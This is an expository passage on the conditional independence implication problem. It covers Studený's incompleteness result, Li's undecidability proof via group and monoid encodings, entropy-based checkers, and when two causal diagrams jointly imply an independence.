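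X₁ ⟂ X₂ | X₃, X₂ ⟂ X₃ | X₄, …, Xₙ₋₁ ⟂ Xₙ | X₁, Xₙ ⟂ X₁ | X₂.

If jointly Gaussian variables satisfy all n statements, and none of the variables is an exact linear function of the others, then X₁ ⟂ X₂, and likewise for every other pair of neighbours. No proper subset of the n statements implies this.

Sullivant's proof of the implication uses the algebra of polynomial ideals, but there is also a short proof using correlations. Let ρ₁₂ be the correlation between X₁ and X₂. For Gaussian variables, X₁ ⟂ X₂ | X₃ means that ρ₁₂ = ρ₁₃ · ρ₂₃. Since ρ₁₃ lies strictly between −1 and 1, either ρ₁₂ is zero or it is strictly smaller in size than ρ₂₃. In the second case, ρ₂₃ isn't zero, so by the next statement it is strictly smaller in size than ρ₃₄, and so on around the cycle, until ρ₁₂ would have to be strictly smaller in size than itself. This is impossible, so ρ₁₂ is zero, and because the variables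 are Gaussian, X₁ and X₂ are independent.

If one statement is missing, each correlation can be larger than the one before it, up to the pair in the missing statement. With four variables, let ρ₄₁ = 0.0001, ρ₁₂ = 0.001, ρ₂₃ = 0.01 and ρ₃₄ = 0.1, and let ρ₁₃ and ρ₂₄ both be 0.1. Three of the four statements hold. For instance, X₁ ⟂ X₂ | X₃ holds because ρ₁₂ = ρ₁₃ · ρ₂₃, or 0.001 = 0.1 · 0.01. X₃ ⟂ X₄ | X₁ fails because it would require ρ₃₄ = 0.00001. No two of these variables are independent. Sullivant uses a construction like this for every n, and concludes that no finite list of rules is complete for Gaussian variables.

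Šimeček (2006), in *Classes of Gaussian, Discrete and Binary Representable Independence Models Have No Finite Characterization*, proves a related result that holds even when variables have only two values. It also holds for Gaussian variables and for discrete variables in general. The result concerns "forbidden minors", small patterns of independence that rule out a larger pattern if they appear in it after we drop some variables and condition on others. In each of the three cases, no finite set of forbidden minors identifies all the patterns that can't occur.

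### Which patterns come from a diagram

A separate theorem resembles Studený's, but it is about recognizing patterns of independence rather than deriving consequences from premises. A causal diagram's pattern is the complete list of independences that d-separation finds in it. The theorem concerns whether a list of rules could tell us if a given collection of independences is the pattern of some diagram. To do so, the rules must hold for every diagram's pattern, and any other collection must break at least one of them.

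*Causal models have no complete axiomatic characterization* (Li, 2008) proves that no complete list of rules exists, even an infinite one. (Sanjiang Li is not the Li who wrote on pairs of Bayesian network structures.) The theorem covers Horn clauses, which have a single conclusion, like all the rules so far, and disjunctive clauses, which conclude that at least one of several statements holds. Geiger and Pearl give an example of a disjunctive clause: if Z has only two values, then X ⟂ Y and X ⟂ Y | Z imply that X ⟂ Z or Y ⟂ Z. This rule can fail if Z has more than two values.

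Li's proof looks at what happens when we ignore a variable. If a pattern obeys a rule, then so does the part of the pattern that concerns only some of the variables, because every application of the rule to those variables was already an application to the whole. So if some list of rules described the diagram patterns exactly, part of a diagram pattern would always be a diagram pattern too. A diagram with five variables shows that it isn't:

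A → B ← U → C ← D.

With U left out, no conditioning set drawn from the other variables separates A from B, B from C, or C from D, but A ⟂ C and B ⟂ D hold. No diagram on A, B, C and D alone can have this pattern. It would need an arrow between each of the three pairs that can't be separated. For A ⟂ C to hold, B would have to be a collider, so the arrow between B and C would point to B. But for B ⟂ D to hold, C would have to be a collider, so the same arrow would point to C.

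Distributions don't have this problem. If we ignore some variables, the rest still have a joint distribution, and its independences are exactly those in the original pattern that involve only the remaining variables. This is why an infinite list of Horn clauses can describe the patterns of distributions but not those of diagrams. Sanjiang Li says it is unknown whether a finite list that includes disjunctive clauses could describe the patterns of distributions. The proof of Studený's theorem seems to rule out such a list too. If a rule's conclusion offers several alternatives, at least one must hold in the distribution for the incomplete cycle, so that alternative is already on our list.

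No finite list of rules can recognize which patterns of independence come from diagrams, but the four semi-graphoid rules are enough to derive every independence that a single diagram implies. Pearl and colleagues state this result for the list of independences that defines a diagram, in which each variable is independent of the other earlier variables given its parents. The four rules derive from this list exactly the independences that d-separation finds.

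### What the theorem leaves possible

A finite complete list would have given us an algorithm for deciding entailment. With finitely many variables there are only finitely many statements, so a program could apply the rules until they produced nothing new. Studený's theorem rules out this approach, but it doesn't rule out other algorithms, because a program can follow a cycle of any length even though each rule has a fixed number of premises.

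Database theory has an example where a program does this. Some constraints on a table say that, for each value of X, every possible value of Y occurs with every possible value of Z, much as in a conditional independence. *On Axiomatization of Probabilistic Conditional Independencies* (Wong and Wang, 2013, though the paper dates from the 1990s) describes work by Sagiv and Walecka (1982) on the case where Z is the same in every constraint. Cycles like the ones above show that no finite list of rules is complete for these constraints. But a new constraint of this kind follows from the given ones if a certain path exists in a graph whose nodes are sets of columns and whose arrows come from the given constraints. Geiger and Pearl cite the same work as proof that a class of statements can have a fast algorithm without a finite complete list of rules. They suspected that conditional independence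 would be harder and might even be undecidable, and a quite different argument later proved that it is undecidable.

Finite lists are complete for several restricted kinds of statement. Geiger and Pearl prove this for unconditional statements and for "saturated" ones, which mention every variable under consideration. In his survey of František Matúš's work, Studený gives the rules Matúš found for functional dependence. Apart from trivial statements about empty sets, they are as follows.

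| Kind of statement | Complete rules |
|---|---|
| Unconditional: X ⟂ Y | Symmetry; decomposition; X ⟂ Y and (X, Y) ⟂ W give X ⟂ (Y, W) |
| Saturated: X ⟂ Y \| Z, where X, Y and Z include every variable | Symmetry; weak union; (X, Y) ⟂ W \| Z and X ⟂ Y \| (Z, W) give X ⟂ (Y, W) \| Z |
| Functional: X determines Y | X determines any part of itself; if X determines Y and Y determines Z, X determines Z; if X determines Y and Z separately, it determines them jointly |

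The saturated case needs its own version of contraction because the usual one has a premise, X ⟂ Y | Z, that doesn't include W. In these first two cases, both the premises and the conclusion must be of the restricted kind. *On the completeness of the semigraphoid axioms …* shows that when only the premises must be saturated, the four semi-graphoid rules derive every conclusion that follows, saturated or not.

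Even where the four rules are enough, a derivation may be very long. Matúš proved that the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of variables, at least when each step handles only statements about two single variables given a set of others.

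## Why no algorithm decides every case

Studený's theorem did not rule out a program that solves the implication problem without a fixed list of rules. *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication* (Cheuk Ting Li, 2022) proved that the problem is undecidable for variables with finitely many values, which means no such program exists. Kühne and Yashfe independently proved the same theorem in *On Entropic and Almost Multilinear Representability of Matroids* (2022).

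Database theory already had a similar result. In 1995 Christian Herrmann proved that no algorithm decides implication for embedded multivalued dependencies, which are constraints on tables that obey the semi-graphoid rules, as independences do. This didn't settle the question for probabilities, because tables and probabilities each have implications that fail for the other. Li replaced most of the details of Herrmann's proof but kept its overall plan, which is to express algebra through independence statements so that a known undecidable question about equations becomes a question about independences.

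### Three variables of equal size

Independence statements can't mention how many values a variable has or how likely each one is. But three variables Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ must all be uniform, with the same number of values, if they meet two conditions:

- any two of them determine the third;
- any two of them are independent.

Both conditions are lists of independence statements, since "X determines Y" means Y ⟂ Y | X.

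To prove the claim, take any value y₁ of Y₁ and any value y₂ of Y₂ that occur. Because Y₁ and Y₂ are independent, y₁ and y₂ sometimes occur together, and Y₃ then has one definite value y₃. Any two of these three values force the third. So "Y₁ = y₁ and Y₂ = y₂" is the same event as "Y₁ = y₁ and Y₃ = y₃", and also the same as "Y₂ = y₂ and Y₃ = y₃". Independence gives the probability of this event in three ways:

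p(y₁) · p(y₂) = p(y₁) · p(y₃) = p(y₂) · p(y₃).

Cancelling common factors gives p(y₁) = p(y₂) = p(y₃). Since y₁ and y₂ were arbitrary, every value of Y₁ has the same probability as every value of Y₂. Y₁ and Y₂ are therefore uniform and have the same number of values, and the same argument extends this to Y₃.

The exclusive-or example is the case with two values. A case with ten values is two random digits and the last digit of their sum. The full sum wouldn't work because it isn't independent of either digit. For example, a sum of 0 means that both digits are 0. In general, we can draw a table with the values of Y₁ as rows, the values of Y₂ as columns and the resulting values of Y₃ as entries. Each value of Y₃ appears exactly once in every row and column, as in a completed sudoku. Mathematicians call such a table a Latin square.

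In an earlier paper, *The Undecidability of Conditional Affine Information Inequalities and Conditional Independence Implication* (2021), Li considered using this gadget to encode equations between whole numbers. A uniform variable with k values can stand for the number k, and a pair of independent variables then stands for a product. But Li saw no way to express addition, so he encoded a puzzle about tiling the plane instead. This encoding required an extra premise that one of the variables has at most two values. The 2022 proof needs no such premise because it does algebra with the values themselves rather than with the number of values.

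### Seven variables that form a group

An abelian group is a set with an addition that works much like ordinary addition: a + b = b + a, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), there is a zero, and every element has a negative. The hours on a clock are an example. Many Latin squares aren't the addition table of any group, so the three-variable gadget alone isn't enough to produce an abelian group.

Li uses seven variables, A₁, A₂, A₃, A₁₂, A₁₃, A₂₃ and A₁₂₃. The subscripts indicate what the variables are meant to be: A₁₂ should be A₁ + A₂, and A₁₂₃ should be A₁ + A₂ + A₃. The premises are that A₁, A₂ and A₃ are mutually independent and that the gadget's conditions hold for six triples:

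(A₁, A₂, A₁₂), (A₁, A₃, A₁₃), (A₂, A₃, A₂₃), (A₁, A₂₃, A₁₂₃), (A₂, A₁₃, A₁₂₃), (A₃, A₁₂, A₁₂₃).

If we draw the variables as points and the triples as lines, we get the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven lines, minus the line through A₁₂, A₁₃ and A₂₃. These three variables also meet the gadget's conditions when the values are bits added by exclusive-or, but they are mutually independent when the values are added modulo 3. The premises allow both cases so that every finite abelian group can occur. Li calls the premises the Fano-non-Fano condition, after the configurations with and without the seventh line.

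To see that the premises force a group, let f, g and h be the functions that compute A₁₂ from (A₁, A₂), A₂₃ from (A₂, A₃), and A₁₃ from (A₁, A₃). Let F, G and K compute A₁₂₃ from (A₁₂, A₃), (A₁, A₂₃) and (A₂, A₁₃). Every combination of values a, b and c of A₁, A₂ and A₃ occurs, and all three routes to A₁₂₃ must agree:

F(f(a, b), c) = G(a, g(b, c)) = K(b, h(a, c)).

This already resembles the laws of addition, but the six functions could all be different. Independence statements don't depend on what we call the values, so we can rename them. We pick one value each of A₁, A₂ and A₃ and call it 0, and we also write 0 for the value of A₁₂₃ when all three are 0. We name each other value of A₁ after the value that A₁₂₃ has when A₂ and A₃ are 0, and do the same for A₂ and A₃. We name each value of A₁₂ after the value that A₁₂₃ has when A₃ is 0, and treat A₁₃ and A₂₃ similarly. With these names,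 if one input of any of the six functions is 0, the output equals the other input. Setting one variable at a time to 0 in the equation above gives:

- c = 0: f(a, b) = G(a, b) = K(b, a)
- a = 0: F(b, c) = g(b, c) = K(b, c)
- b = 0: F(a, c) = G(a, c) = h(a, c)

So all six functions are the same, and we can write them as +. The first line gives a + b = b + a, and the original equation gives (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). Negatives exist because every row of a Latin square contains 0. Conversely, any finite abelian group satisfies the premises if we choose A₁, A₂ and A₃ independently and uniformly from it and add them as the subscripts indicate.

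### Maps on the group

The next ingredient is an additive map, a function g from the group to itself with g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b). Doubling is an example. Li represents g by the variable

U = A₁ − g(A₂).

Independence statements have to force U to have this form, and two helper variables make that possible. They are meant to be V = A₁ − g(A₂ + A₃) and W = A₁ + A₃ − g(A₂). The premises make U, V and W uniform with as many values as A₁, and add five conditions:

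- given A₂, U and A₁ determine each other, and so do W and A₁₃;
- given A₂₃, V and A₁ determine each other;
- given A₃, U and V determine each other, and so do U and W.

The condition on U and A₁ means that, for each value of A₂, U is A₁ with its values renamed. We can choose names so that U = A₁ and W = A₁ + A₃ when A₂ = 0. Then W = U + A₃ when A₂ = 0, and since U and A₃ always determine W in the same way, W = U + A₃ for every value of A₂. With A₂ fixed, W depends only on the sum A₁ + A₃. If we increase A₁ and reduce A₃ by the same amount, W stays the same, so U must increase by that amount. Therefore U = A₁ + s(A₂) for some function s. V depends on A₂ and A₃ only through their sum, and the conditions on V imply in a similar way that s is additive, meaning s(b + c) = s(b) + s(c). The function g is the negative of s.

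One functional dependence is then enough to state that one map is the composition of two others. Let

U₁ = A₁ − g₁(A₂), U₂ = A₂ − g₂(A₃), U₃ = A₁ − g₃(A₃).

U₁ and U₂ together determine U₃ exactly when g₃(x) = g₁(g₂(x)) for every x. If the equation always holds, then U₃ = U₁ + g₁(U₂). If it fails for some x, then two outcomes have the same U₁ and U₂ but different values of U₃, so U₁ and U₂ don't determine U₃. In the first outcome, A₁, A₂ and A₃ are all 0, and so are U₁, U₂ and U₃. In the second, A₁ = g₁(g₂(x)), A₂ = g₂(x) and A₃ = x, which makes U₁ and U₂ 0 but U₃ nonzero. The maps g₁, g₂ and g₃ use different pairs of the variables A₁, A₂ and A₃, and Li adds more helper variables to convert a map from one pair to another.

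### From equations to independences

A monoid is a set with an associative multiplication and an element 1 such that multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Functions from a set to itself form a monoid if xy means applying y and then x. The word problem for finite monoids is to decide whether given equations force another equation to hold in every finite monoid. For example, xy = 1 forces yx = 1. In a finite monoid the powers of y must repeat, so y^m = y^(m+k) for some positive m and k. Multiplying both sides on the left by x^m gives 1 = y^k, so y has an inverse, which must be x. This implication can fail in an infinite monoid. If y adds 1 to every natural number and x subtracts 1 but leaves 0 alone, then xy = 1, but yx sends 0 to 1.

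In 1966 Yuri Gurevich proved that no algorithm can answer every question of this kind. Li translates each question into an instance of the implication problem:

1. The seven variables and their premises supply an abelian group.
2. Each letter in the equations becomes a variable U that represents an additive map.
3. Each given equation, such as xy = z, becomes a premise about composition.
4. The equation in question, say x = z, becomes the conclusion that the variable for z determines the variable for x, which holds exactly when the two maps are equal.

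Additive maps form a monoid, so if the given equations force x = z in every finite monoid, they also force it for additive maps, and the entailment holds. The converse requires copying every finite monoid into the additive maps on some group. The group we use consists of lists of bits, with one bit for each element of the monoid, added by exclusive-or. An element m corresponds to the map that moves the bit at each position p to position mp, adding any bits that arrive at the same position. Different elements give different maps, because m moves the bit at position 1 to position m.

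For example, xx = x does not imply x = 1, because the numbers 0 and 1 form a monoid under multiplication, and 0 · 0 = 0. We can represent 0 by the map that sends both values of a bit to 0, so the variable for x is A₁, while the variable for 1 is the exclusive-or of A₁ and A₂. Three fair bits and their exclusive-ors then satisfy all the premises, but the exclusive-or of A₁ and A₂ doesn't determine A₁, so the entailment fails too.

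An algorithm for the implication problem would therefore solve the word problem for finite monoids, which no algorithm can do. The proof relies heavily on functional dependences, in which a variable appears on both sides. In a 2021 paper, Li shows how to rewrite any implication problem using only statements whose three sets share no variables, so the problem is still undecidable for the kind of statement Studený considered.

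Kühne and Yashfe start from the word problem for finite groups, which A. M. Slobodskoi proved undecidable in 1981. They translate it into the question of whether a given matroid is entropic. A matroid assigns a rank to each subset of a finite set, following rules modelled on the dimension of the space that a set of vectors spans. It is entropic if some random variables have joint entropies proportional to its ranks. An algorithm for the implication problem could also decide whether a matroid is entropic, so neither problem has an algorithm. Their proof is longer than Li's, but it also shows that no algorithm can decide, for every choice of authorized groups of people, whether a secret can be shared so that each person's share is only as large as the secret, authorized groups can recover the secret, and other groups learn nothing about it.

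### Valid entailments cannot be listed

The search described earlier eventually finds a counterexample to every false entailment. For the false entailment from X ⟂ Y and X ⟂ Z to X ⟂ Z | Y, it stops at two values per variable, where there are eight unknown probabilities and the exclusive-or distribution is a solution. Trying only fractions as probabilities might not be enough, because a polynomial equation may have only irrational solutions, but Tarski's algorithm covers those too.

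No program can list exactly the valid entailments, since combining it with the program that lists the invalid ones would decide the implication problem. Now suppose that a proof system proves only valid entailments and that a program can check its proofs. Another program could then go through all possible texts in order of length, check each one, and print any entailment it proves. Since this program can't print every valid entailment, some valid entailments have no proof in the system.

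Studený's theorem covers only lists of rules with a limited number of premises, so it doesn't apply to a list that includes his circular rule for every cycle length. This list is infinite, but a program can easily check whether a step follows one of its rules. Li's theorem implies that the list is still incomplete, as is any other infinite list of valid rules whose use a program can check. Some methods are stronger than the semi-graphoid rules, as Li notes in his paper on pairs of diagrams, but none of them can be complete.

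If ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent, it can't prove every valid entailment, although it is strong enough for almost all of mathematics. Consider a program that goes through all proofs in ZFC and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program never stops, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC can't prove that it never stops. The translations from programs to monoids and from monoids to independences turn the program into an entailment that holds if and only if the program never stops. So if ZFC is consistent, this entailment is valid but ZFC can't prove it. Li describes a construction of this kind for pairs of diagrams, and adds that the diagrams would be enormous.

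### How large a counterexample can be

No algorithm can compute, for every entailment question, a limit on the number of values per variable that a search for counterexamples needs to consider. If we had such an algorithm, we could search up to that limit and, if we found no counterexample, conclude that the entailment holds. That would decide the implication problem, which is undecidable.

Let B(k) be the smallest number for which every false entailment about k variables has a counterexample with at most B(k) values per variable. B(k) is finite because there are only finitely many questions about k variables. But no computable function of k is an upper bound for it, not even an exponential tower of k twos. Finding no counterexample with up to a million values per variable doesn't by itself prove the entailment.

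Li proves the corresponding result for network coding, where messages travel through a network and each receiver must recover the messages it needs. Nodes may combine messages, for instance by sending the exclusive-or of two bits over a single link. Earlier work had found networks that need an alphabet whose size is doubly exponential in the size of the network. Li shows that no computable function of the network's size bounds the alphabet needed, and that no algorithm can decide whether a given network has a working code.

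These results hold only when the number of variables is unlimited, a condition that *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* (2026) includes in its statement of the theorem. The problem is decidable for any fixed number of variables, but the answers still have to be worked out. According to the same paper, the full list of possible combinations of independences is known only for up to four variables.

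### A checker with three answers

A practical program can alternate between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample until it finds one or runs out of time. It then returns "proved", "refuted by this example" or "unknown". Anyone can check the first two answers, because the program also supplies the proof or the counterexample, which is a table of probabilities.

A program can look for proofs by treating the 2ᵏ − 1 joint entropies of k variables as unknown numbers. It requires every conditional entropy and every conditional mutual information to be non-negative, as Claude Shannon's theory implies, and sets the conditional mutual informations in the premises to zero. It then uses linear programming to determine whether the one in the conclusion must also be zero. According to Abo Khamis and colleagues, this takes at most exponential time, and software for it exists. The method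 can prove the circular rule for any particular cycle length, because the proof in the previous section uses only facts of this kind.

The method misses some valid entailments. An example from Abo Khamis and colleagues is that the four statements

C ⟂ D | A, C ⟂ D | B, A ⟂ B and B ⟂ C | D

together entail C ⟂ D. The proof uses a family of inequalities discovered by František Matúš, which hold for every whole number n ≥ 1:

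I(C; D) ≤ I(C; D | A) + (n + 3)/2 · I(C; D | B) + I(A; B) + (n − 1)/2 · I(B; C | D) + (1/n) · I(B; D | C).

The premises make the first four terms on the right zero, so I(C; D) is at most I(B; D | C)/n. Since this is true for every n, I(C; D) is zero. Results by Tarik Kaced and Andrei Romashchenko rule out replacing the family with a single inequality that bounds I(C; D) by fixed multiples of the four quantities in the premises.

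| Does this entailment hold? | Checker's answer |
|---|---|
| X ⟂ Y and X ⟂ Z \| Y entail X ⟂ Z | Proved by Shannon's inequalities |
| X ⟂ Y and X ⟂ Z entail X ⟂ Z \| Y | Refuted by the exclusive-or of two fair bits |
| The four statements above entail C ⟂ D | Unknown with Shannon's inequalities alone; proved if we add Matúš's |
| The entailment built from the search for a contradiction in ZFC | Unknown for any checker whose proofs ZFC can reproduce, if ZFC is consistent |

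If a checker answers "unknown" about a false entailment, running it longer will eventually show that the entailment is false, but nobody can compute in advance how long that will take. If the entailment is valid, running the checker longer may never help, and it may need new inequalities or axioms. There is no best checker, because we can improve any checker by adding a valid entailment it can't prove, and the improved version will still miss others.

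### Approximate independence and other related problems

A conditional mutual information estimated from data is at best a small number, not exactly zero, so it may be more useful to ask whether a conclusion nearly holds when its premises nearly hold. The answer can differ from the one for exact independence. Abo Khamis and colleagues report that Kaced and Romashchenko found entailments that are valid for exact independence but fail in the limit. For each of these, there is a sequence of distributions in which the conditional mutual informations of the premises shrink to zero while that of the conclusion doesn't.

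The approximate problem is also undecidable. In *On the Recognition Problem for Limits of Entropy Functions*, Yashfe (2025) considers a list of whole numbers, one for each subset of n variables. He proves that no algorithm can always determine whether n variables can have joint entropies as close as we like to those numbers. By an argument in his earlier work with Kühne, this implies that approximate implication is undecidable.

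Li's proof doesn't carry over directly, because variables that nearly determine one another needn't be related by any exact function. Yashfe instead treats entropies like dimensions in geometry. A variable with entropy 1 is a point, and two independent points span a line, which has entropy 2. The three bits of the exclusive-or example are three points on one line, because any two of them have joint entropy 2, and so do all three together. Yashfe proves a version of Desargues' theorem, a classical result about triangles in perspective, for limits of entropies. He then uses it to recover the multiplication of a group.

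Li's theorem also implies that no algorithm can always decide whether some linear inequalities between entropies imply another, because every independence statement is an inequality of this kind, I(X; Y | Z) ≤ 0. For these more general questions, it isn't clear that a search can find every counterexample. Abo Khamis and colleagues explain that the conditions now involve logarithms, which Tarski's algorithm can't handle, and that Tarski's question of whether any algorithm can handle them is still open. In 2020, they also listed as open whether an algorithm can decide if a single linear inequality, with no premises, holds for all distributions. Li's theorem doesn't answer that question, because his translation needs premises to build the group.

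## When one causal diagram follows from others

Researchers often state their knowledge as a causal diagram rather than a list of independences. Deciding whether one diagram follows from others is easy when there is only one premise, but not when there are two. The proof that no algorithm decides every entailment doesn't settle the question for diagrams, because it uses long lists of independences chosen for the purpose, and a single diagram can't express every such list.

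### One diagram as the premise

*On characterizing Inclusion of Bayesian Networks* (Kočka, Bouckaert and Studený, 2013) studies the inclusion problem of whether a diagram L implies every independence that another diagram K implies. If it does, every distribution that satisfies L also satisfies K, so L entails K. K may imply a huge number of independences, but it is enough to check that L implies the ones that define K, namely that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents in K. This takes one run of a fast d-separation algorithm on L for each variable.

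For example, let K be the chain X → Y → Z, and let L have the same variables but only the arrow X → Y. K implies only one independence, X ⟂ Z | Y. It holds in L because no path reaches Z, so L entails K. K doesn't entail L, because L implies Y ⟂ Z and K has an arrow between Y and Z. In general, removing arrows from a diagram produces a diagram that entails the original.

Two different diagrams can also entail each other. The chain X → Y → Z has the factorization P(x) · P(y | x) · P(z | y). The first two factors multiply to P(x, y), which we can also write as P(y) · P(x | y). Doing the same with Y and Z gives three versions of the same product:

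P(x) · P(y | x) · P(z | y) = P(y) · P(x | y) · P(z | y) = P(z) · P(y | z) · P(x | y).

These are the factorizations of X → Y → Z, X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z. The same distributions satisfy all three diagrams, namely those in which X ⟂ Z | Y. Diagrams that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. The collider X → Y ← Z isn't equivalent to these three, because it implies X ⟂ Z instead.

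Kočka and colleagues give a new proof of a well-known test for Markov equivalence. Two diagrams are equivalent exactly when they have arrows between the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and the same immoralities. An immorality is a collider whose two parents have no arrow between them. We can also get from any diagram to any equivalent one by reversing one arrow at a time. Reversing a → b is legal when the parents of b are exactly a and the parents of a. The factors for a and b then multiply to the joint probability of a and b given their shared parents, which is the same whichever comes first. In the chain X → Y → Z, we can reverse X → Y and then Y → Z. We can't start with Y → Z, because Y has a parent that Z lacks, and the reversal would create a collider at Y.

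The chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z fit exactly the same observational data, although changing X can affect Z only in the first. If the order of the variables is known and none are hidden, two different diagrams that agree with that order are never observationally equivalent, as Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2025) note in *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables*. In a feedforward neural network, the wiring determines this order because each layer receives input only from earlier layers.

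Comparing arrows and colliders isn't enough when the diagrams have different numbers of arrows. Kočka and colleagues show this with a four-variable example, and the following pair behaves in the same way:

- L is the chain A → B → C → D.
- K has the arrows A → B, D → B, B → C and D → C.

L does not entail K. K implies A ⟂ D, because both of its paths from A to D contain a collider, but A and D are generally dependent in L. Simple checks do not reveal this. Every pair of variables with an arrow in L also has one in K. L has no colliders, and wherever L has a path through three variables, K either has the same kind of path or joins its two ends directly.

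Christopher Meek conjectured in 1997 that if L entails K, we can turn L into K by adding arrows and making legal reversals, with every diagram along the way still entailing K. David Chickering proved this in 2002, and *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures* (2011) gives another proof. Because of this result, programs that learn diagrams from data can search by changing one arrow at a time.

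### Two diagrams as premises

Suppose that two researchers study the same four variables and each arrives at a correct diagram. In an example from Li, one diagram is the chain W → X → Y → Z, which implies (W, X) ⟂ Z | Y. The other implies only (W, X) ⟂ Y. For instance, it could have an arrow from W to X and arrows from W, X and Y to Z. By contraction, the two independences give

(W, X) ⟂ (Y, Z).

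Neither diagram alone implies this. Four copies of one bit satisfy the chain but violate the conclusion. The second diagram allows Z to be a copy of W, which also violates the conclusion. Together, the two diagrams are equivalent to the chain without its middle arrow, which leaves only W → X and Y → Z.

Sometimes no single diagram expresses what two diagrams jointly imply. The collider X → Z ← Y implies X ⟂ Y, and the collider X → Y ← Z implies X ⟂ Z. A single diagram that implied both would have no arrow between X and either of the other variables, so it would also imply X ⟂ (Y, Z). But if Y and Z are independent fair bits and X is their exclusive-or, the distribution satisfies both colliders and violates X ⟂ (Y, Z). Li credits Del Sagrado and Moral with observing earlier that combined diagrams can behave in these ways.

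One way to combine two diagrams is to list all the independences that either implies and apply the semi-graphoid rules to the list. This works in the first example, but the rules are incomplete, so it can miss consequences. Li proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every pair of diagrams over the same variables and every independence, whether the diagrams jointly imply the independence. This remains true even when the independence involves only three single variables. The result also means that no program can convert every pair of diagrams into a richer data structure from which another program could read off the answers.

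This result doesn't follow immediately from the undecidability of the implication problem. For any single independence A ⟂ B | C, some diagram imposes it and nothing else. We put the variables of C first, then A and B, then all the others, and draw every arrow that fits this order except those between A and B. A list of a thousand independences becomes a thousand diagrams, so the earlier theorem shows undecidability only when the number of diagrams is unlimited. Li points out that in practice people usually want to combine only a few.

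The same construction shows that the theorem also holds when the conclusion is a diagram. If an algorithm could decide whether two diagrams entail a third, we could choose a third diagram that imposes only A ⟂ B | C and use the algorithm to decide whether the first two imply this independence.

| What we know | Does a given independence or diagram follow? |
|---|---|
| The distribution satisfies diagram G₁ | Decidable by d-separation |
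| It satisfies G₁ or G₂, but we don't know which | Decidable by running d-separation on each |
| It satisfies both G₁ and G₂ | Undecidable |

### How two diagrams can impose a function

The undecidability proof for lists of independences relies on functional dependences, which no collection of diagrams can impose. Independent coin flips satisfy every diagram, but none of them is a function of the others. Li avoids this problem by imposing functional dependences on the information the variables give about something else.

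A sufficient statistic of X for U is a function T of X that keeps all the information X contains about U, so that U ⟂ X | T. The smallest such T is the list of probabilities of U's values given X. For example, if U is a coin flip, and X consists of a copy of U and an unrelated die roll, the smallest T is equivalent to the copy alone. If X is independent of U, the smallest T is constant. Independent coin flips are then no longer an obstacle, because their smallest statistics are all constants, and a constant is a function of any variable.

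Suppose that one diagram contains the chain U → Y → X → Z and the other contains U → Z → Y. The first implies U ⟂ Z | Y, and the second implies U ⟂ Y | Z. For values y and z that occur together, this gives

p(u | y) = p(u | y, z) = p(u | z).

Let T be this list of probabilities for the values of U. The equation shows that T is a function of Y alone and also of Z alone. The first diagram implies Y ⟂ Z | X, so T ⟂ T | X, and X determines T. Each of the three variables therefore determines T. As in Studený's circular rule, information about U can't increase in either direction, so it must stay the same.

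To make one statistic a function of two others, we take three sets of these variables, numbered 1 to 3, and let U stand for U₁, U₂ and U₃ together. The first diagram has a chain Uᵢ → Yᵢ → Xᵢ → Zᵢ for each i. The second has Uᵢ → Zᵢ → Yᵢ for each i, as well as U₁ → X₁, U₂ → X₂ and

X₁ → X₃ ← X₂.

The argument now has two steps:

1. In the second diagram, X₃ has no other arrows, so X₃ ⟂ Y₃ | (X₁, X₂). Both X₃ and Y₃ contain T₃, so T₃ ⟂ T₃ | (X₁, X₂). Therefore X₁ and X₂ determine T₃.
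2. In the first diagram, X₁, X₂ and Y₃ are independent given U, so X₁ and X₂ give information about Y₃ only through what they reveal about U. T₁ and T₂ already contain all of that, so T₁ and T₂ determine T₃.

A question with several functional dependences needs a separate copy of each Xᵢ for each dependence. Li places the copies one after another between Yᵢ and Zᵢ in the first diagram, where they all contain Tᵢ. The arrows that impose one dependence then don't interfere with the others. A question with n variables and k functional dependences produces two diagrams with n(k + 3) nodes each.

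The earlier proof also needs many independences between pairs of variables. A diagram can make one group of the variables Uᵢ, and therefore their statistics, mutually independent by having no arrows between them, but two diagrams provide only two such groups. Li replaces the remaining independences with functional dependences, using a counting argument. Let V₁, V₂ and V₃ be independent and uniform with m values each, which gives m³ equally likely combinations. Suppose A, B and C have at most m values each, and (A, B, C) and (V₁, V₂, V₃) determine each other. Then A, B and C must also have m³ equally likely combinations, which is possible only if they are independent. So the proof can add a variable C with these properties instead of requiring A ⟂ B. A further circular argument ensures that all the variables are uniform and have the same number of values.

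Li also has to turn the conclusion into an ordinary independence. Suppose the original question is whether V₁ must determine V₂. Li adds a duplicate V₂′ of V₂ and asks whether the diagrams imply Y₂ ⟂ Y₂′ | Y₁. If V₁ doesn't have to determine V₂, some distribution satisfies the original premises but leaves V₂ uncertain given V₁. Setting Uᵢ, Xᵢ, Yᵢ and Zᵢ all equal to Vᵢ then satisfies both diagrams. Y₂ and Y₂′ are now identical and still uncertain given Y₁, so they can't be independent given Y₁. Conversely, if V₁ must determine V₂, the same holds for their statistics. Those statistics are the only connection between Y₂ and Y₂′ once Y₁ is known, so Y₂ and Y₂′ are independent given Y₁.

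This translation turns the ZFC entailment from the previous section into two specific diagrams and one independence among three single variables. If ZFC is consistent, the two diagrams together entail the independence, but ZFC can't prove that they do. We can still use d-separation to check whether either diagram alone implies this or any other given independence, in time proportional to the number of arrows in that diagram.

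The theorem may not apply to simpler kinds of diagram. One such kind is a Markov chain, a diagram like W → X → Y → Z that may include only some of the variables. An algorithm can decide what one chain implies, but no algorithm can do so for an unlimited number of chains, and Li leaves open whether one can for two. Chains matter for interpretability because they can express the finding that everything a later group of units contains about the input passes through an earlier group. It is also unknown whether an algorithm can decide if a list of independences is equivalent to a given diagram. D-separation decides whether the diagram implies the list, but no algorithm can decide in general whether the list implies the diagram.

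### Diagrams with hidden variables

A hypothesis about a neural network usually names a few groups of units and leaves out the rest. The omitted units may influence several of the named groups, or carry influence from one to another. Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024) discuss both roles of latent (hidden) variables in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*.

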